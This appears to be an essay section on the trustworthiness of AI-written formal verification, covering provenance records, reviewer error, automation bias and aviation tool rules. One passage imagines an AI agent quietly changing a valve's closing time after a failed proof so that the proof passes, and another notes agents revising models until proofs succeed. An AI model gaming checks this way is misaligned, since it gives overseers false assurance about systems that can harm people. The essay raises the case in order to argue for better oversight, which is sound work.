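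One of the reading programs cited ten sentences from ten publications as evidence that the enzyme MAOA binds the enzyme MAOB. All ten sentences were real, but they described a statistical "association", which the program misread as physical binding. Checking the quotations against the publications would not have revealed the mistake, but an expert can see it by reading a single sentence in context.

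Agreement between different reading programs was better evidence than repetition by one program, but several programs could still misread the same sentence. Three of them read "our preliminary attempts have not identified direct phosphorylation" as a report that phosphorylation had occurred. Bachman and colleagues knew that the programs' mistakes weren't quite independent, but assumed they were when extending the belief score to several programs.

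Belief scores are useful for deciding which statements to check first. They would help less with the tank, because the closing time may come from one sentence in one manual. In INDRA, too, 63 percent of the statements rest on one sentence or one database entry.

### Shared formats and failed attempts

Records are more useful if different companies' software can read them. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for describing provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. For the tank, a PROV record can show that an activity (the translation) used one entity (the manual) and produced another (the formula), and that an agent (the language model) carried it out.

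PROV's basic links show which assumptions a guarantee derives from, but not whether it needs all of them or only some. Recording the two alternative proofs of $G$ would therefore require extra information. Language-model agents also lack an agreed format for recording their work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what such agents do, lists a unified format among the open problems, along with ways to assure people that a trace is genuine.

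A full history should include failed attempts. Suppose an AI agent first wrote that the valve closes within 3 minutes, the proof failed, and the agent then changed the number to 1. The finished formal model would look the same as if the agent had honestly misread the manual. The history would show that the number changed just after a failed proof, which is a strong reason to check the manual. Ammann's thesis for ARIA proposes a database of formal models that keeps abandoned branches and dead ends for provenance, but this is still a design goal.

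Every history also has a starting point that people have to trust for some other reason. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) is unusually clear about this. In its system, automated agents write and audit the formalizations of each source, and the system freezes each version so that later changes are visible. The paper states that the chain of provenance ends at the loop in which these agents propose and criticise formalizations and a proof checker tests them. It also distinguishes the claim that a formalization has been through this audit from the claim that it is faithful to its source.

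### What has no record

If the formal model leaves out a second pipe into the tank, it makes no assumption about that pipe, so there is no record to trace. Tracing from the source to the formal model will expose the omission if the archive contains a plumbing diagram that shows the pipe. If a builder added the pipe later without updating the diagram, only a visit to the tank is likely to reveal it.

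Tacit assumptions are also hard to record because nobody wrote them as separate statements. A formalizer might use a single variable, "level", for both the amount of water in the tank and the sensor reading. This builds in the assumption that the sensor is always right. A provenance record for the variable would probably quote a sentence about the tank's capacity, and a reviewer could confirm that the quotation is accurate without thinking about the sensor. To find such assumptions, someone has to ask what must be true for the formal model to fit the real tank.

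A perfect record can also trace an assumption to a source that is wrong, such as the data sheet for an older valve. Once someone times the real valve and finds the error, the company can use the record to find every other formal model that relied on that data sheet. If it has the same valve in 40 tanks, it can check all 40 without waiting for each one to overflow.

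## What human reviewers can check, and how far a proof is over-trusted

Most of the remedies so far end with a person reading a record, answering a question or, as Ammann proposes, auditing a whole formal model. This can be a lot of work, as in Shashank's hardware study, where people would have had to review 73 of 104 cases even though every design was correct. The work is worth doing only if people can recognise a wrong formal statement.

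### 123 libraries and 180 million lines of proof

Proving something simple can make review easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

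EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that each of the 239 compiled test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 MB. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles mentions a billion lines for the same project, so the two figures probably count different things. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

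People still have to read the properties being proved. The basic requirement, that the program doesn't crash, is the same for every library, so a reviewer has to understand it only once. Engineers had already written the fuzz tests for another purpose, and Anthropic expressed the tests' expected outcomes as formal properties. Claude therefore had little influence over what counted as a failure, which protects well against error laundering.

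Reviewers also have to check the formal model of the computer, which describes a RISC-V processor and how Linux treats a running program. Keles points out that because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust a compiler or write a separate formal model for each programming language. But Keles still calls the trusted part "huge" and wants extra validation of both the processor and the Linux descriptions. A mistake in either could affect all 239 proofs. OpenNET gives the length of the proofs but not the length of these descriptions, which would matter more to a reviewer.

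Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and the trusted components that were not yet public, and has invited outsiders to verify them, so at least part of the review will come after the announcement.

The guarantee covers only programs with one thread, no dynamically loaded libraries and a fixed amount of memory, running on hardware that works correctly. It covers crashes much better than wrong answers. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could pass, unless its fuzz test checked the picture.

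Within those limits the project did a lot of good. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. That description could have been wrong, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

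A short specification can still be hard to review if its source is long. VentureBeat describes a customer of Theorem who deployed 16,000 lines of generated code without reading them, relying instead on an executable specification of a few hundred lines that condensed a 1,500-page PDF. A person can read that specification in an afternoon but would need much longer to find out what it omits from the PDF.

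### How often people miss a wrong statement

An error can be hard to see even in a single line. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. The informal claim is deliberately false. It is that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). An AI formalizer kept every number when it translated the claim into Lean, but it declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so Lean will accept a vacuous proof of the false claim. A reviewer who compares the numbers with the original will find nothing wrong.

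Experts miss such flaws too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for a function that returns the elements common to two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Automated tests exposed this flaw, and in the full evaluation they found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed.

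Human-written statements also contain many errors. miniF2F is a collection of 488 mathematics problems that people translated into formal languages, and researchers have used it for years to compare AI provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems. Some of these were simplifications, so the share with a serious error is lower.

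The best controlled evidence comes from robotics. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to call specifications valid, so they did worse on the invalid ones, where mistakes create false assurance. Familiarity with formal methods affected accuracy, but participants who had it also tended to be overconfident. The participants judged consequences in a game, which differs from comparing a formula with a manual, but the result casts doubt on any plan that relies on people reading formulas.

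Reviewers also need to know the subject. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes having Claude formalize a new theorem in financial mathematics. After three weeks, Claude had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Traytel works on tools for Isabelle but admits being "quite clueless" about the theorem's field. Traytel's second cousin, one of the theorem's authors, knows the field well. They could review the statement together, but if the cousin can't read Isabelle, Traytel would have to explain it in ordinary language, and might describe the intended theorem rather than the one written in Isabelle.

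Sometimes the problem may be that nobody has compared the formal statement with the claim it is meant to express. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13 percent) in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. This comparison is easier for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's proof has 17.4 million lines, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state with definitions from Lean's main library. A world model has no such short and famous statement.

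### Judging examples instead of formulas

In Lahiri's proposal, called intent formalization, an AI system translates a user's request into checkable statements, which can range from a simple test to a full specification for a verifier. Only the user knows what the request was meant to achieve, and most users can't read formulas, but they can usually tell whether a particular result is right. The system therefore has the user judge concrete cases to find out whether it understood the request.

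Lahiri's main example is a tool called TiCoder. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those. It might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps the duplicate, and the user has settled part of the specification without seeing it.

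In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40 to 84 percent. The developers also found the work less demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. It also tested how well people judge programs, so we can't assume the same gain for people who judge a formal model.

An operator who has watched the valve can easily say whether it might still be open 2 minutes after the order, so the method would suit the tank quite well if TiCoder's questions included this one. But TiCoder only generates questions about cases where its candidates disagree, so this question will never come up if a language model has written "1 minute" into all of them. The gift-card rule in Shashank's study was such a case, because all three language models interpreted it the same way.

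A few approved examples also leave most situations untested. Lahiri lists how to choose what to ask people as an open problem, partly because generating many versions of a large system takes a lot of computation. One promising way to cover more situations is to show people invariants, which are properties that hold throughout a module. Lahiri thinks a single well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For the tank, a reviewer might approve the rule that the water inside always equals what came in minus what went out.

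Tolmach and Klaus prefer to reduce the number of translations that people have to judge. If a conventional program translates code into a formal model by fixed rules, people can review the rules once, or even prove them correct, and fixing a rule corrects every translation that uses it. When a language model does the translating, each result needs its own review. Translation by fixed rules works for program code because code has defined rules of meaning, which a valve manual lacks.

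### Whether a "verified" label makes people less careful

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people read a specification less carefully when they know it comes with a proof. The evidence that they might is from other kinds of automation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but failed to report a few events. They responded correctly to 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students without it. The aid was reliable about what it reported, and students stopped looking for events it missed. Someone who reads a certificate is in a similar situation.

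Expertise only partly protects reviewers from over-trusting an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from 80 to 20 percent, and that of the most experienced fell from 82 to about 46 percent.

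It's hard to know how far these results apply to reviewers of formal models, who may have a week to respond when a pilot has only seconds. Some people also distrust proofs more than they should. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that Claude had formalized one of the company's software toolkits and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. According to Tolmach and Klaus, some readers who replied concluded that verification now took only a prompt, while others thought nobody knew what such proofs verify.

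Keles trusts a report of a bug more than a claim of verification, because a person can check the bug. That seems right for AI-written work. If Claude reports that a certain file crashes a program, anyone can open the file and see, but to accept a report that no file crashes it, people have to trust the formal model.

### What gives a proof its authority

In *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification would never play the role in computing that proof plays in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, look for holes and use the result in their own work. A verification is too long and dull for anyone to do this. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who leaves a verifier running for several hours and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof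 and the word "VERIFIED".

They also objected that real specifications are complicated and keep changing. They argued that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if the two were derived independently. In practice, programmers adjust each to fit the other until they match. An AI agent that revises a formal model until the proof succeeds does the same thing much faster.

The philosopher James Fetzer gave a different reason for doubt in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm, or about an abstract machine whose rules we define, but a running program depends on a physical computer, and we can learn how that computer will behave only by observing it. This objection applies even to a flawless proof, so more careful readers would not resolve it.

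Ten researchers wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer's article should never have been published. Defenders of verification replied that no competent person claimed certainty about physical machines, and that engineers' calculations are useful even though they describe an idealised bridge. This is a good reply, but it concedes Fetzer's main point, and the people who buy verified software may not know that experts accept it.

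The three objections in this dispute concern different links in the first section's chain of inclusions. Fetzer's argument concerns the left link, between the real system and the formal model. The complaint about specifications concerns the right link, between the specification and what people want. The argument about unread proofs concerns the middle link, and it is weaker now because a small checker can read proofs far more reliably than people can.

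Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives three reasons why AI has made engineers excited about formal verification, which most of them used to ignore. AI agents write programs that people don't understand, so people need another source of assurance. AI also makes verification faster and easier. And Gavran expects that once anyone can write programs very quickly, all further gains will come from making sure the programs are correct. But the people who commission the proofs may understand the specification no better than they understand the program.

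In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to be convinced without good reason. Lean does part of the sceptic's job, but Friedman finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic.

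When a proof checker replaces a human reader, much of what a mathematician loses is understanding. The owner of a water tank doesn't need to understand the proof. But a human sceptic would also ask where the figure of 1 minute came from, and a proof checker can't check the figure's source.

### Independence and tools in aviation

Aviation has rules for tools that might hide an error. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure could be. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives. For 30 of them, someone other than the item's developer must do the checking, or a tool must do equivalent work. At level D, where a failure would have minor effects, the standard requires this independence for only 2 of 26 objectives.

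A team may also use a tool to skip or shorten a required step. If nobody checks the tool's output, the team must first qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable enough for the job. A companion document, DO-330, explains how. A tool that generates flight code could put an error into the aircraft, so for level A software it needs the strictest of five qualification levels. A tool that only looks for errors could miss one but not create one, so it needs one of the two least strict levels.

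A small proof checker fits this scheme well, but a language model that writes formal models fits it badly. Although it produces no flight code, it doesn't belong with the checking tools if engineers use the formal model to choose the tank's threshold, because a wrong closing time would then end up in the controller. The team would also have to state what the tool is required to do and then test it. Nobody knows how to test the requirement "Write a faithful formal model of any system we describe", and each new version of the language model would need testing again.

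Under the rules, a team doesn't have to qualify a tool if people fully check its output. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires the team to describe and justify every assumption in a formal analysis. Both rules rely on human reviewers, whose record of checking formal statements isn't very good.

Independence is harder to define if both parties use the same language model. Suppose one engineer has a language model write the tank's formal model, and an engineer in another department asks the same language model whether the result matches the manual. Both engineers sign off, and the second has no stake in the first one's work, but neither has read the manual, and the language model may have misread the same line both times.

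The aviation rule ensured that a second person looked at the evidence. It didn't guarantee statistically independent errors, since people working separately also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. To make sure the second engineer still examines the evidence, a company could require them to read the source and write down the closing time before seeing any AI-written summary. It could also record which language models each engineer used, and occasionally plant errors to see how many both engineers miss.

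### Wording a guarantee

Keles wants people to say that they have verified certain properties of software, instead of calling it "formally verified software", and to list what they proved, trusted and left out. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, gives similar advice from experience with verified open-source libraries, and warns against oversimplifying to reach a larger audience.

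Some projects already tell readers clearly which components they have to trust. The Ethereum Foundation's list for its verification of SP1, a virtual machine, includes Lean's kernel and a formal description of the RISC-V processor. The Foundation also describes a less obvious risk in how Lean translates what people write into the simpler language of its kernel. A bug in that translation couldn't make the kernel accept a contradiction, but it could make the kernel check a valid proof of the wrong statement.

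A good guarantee should also name the author of each important assumption and say whether anyone has tested it. The engineer in the tank example told the owner that the controller was "formally verified against overflow". A better version would be:

> A verifier has accepted a proof that the water stays below 95 litres in a formal model of the tank. A language model wrote the formal model, which assumes that water enters through one pipe at no more than 10 litres a minute, that the level sensor is accurate, and that the valve is fully closed within 1 minute of the order. The language model took the closing time from page 14 of the valve manual. Nobody has checked that page or timed the valve. If the valve takes more than 1.5 minutes to close, the proof no longer rules out an overflow. We have not tested the tank at full water pressure.

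This version is less reassuring than the original, and an owner who reads it will probably ask someone to time the valve. If the valve takes 3 minutes, the engineer can lower the threshold to 60 litres and run the proof again with the measured time. The engineer can then replace the sentences about the manual with the test date and the tester's name.
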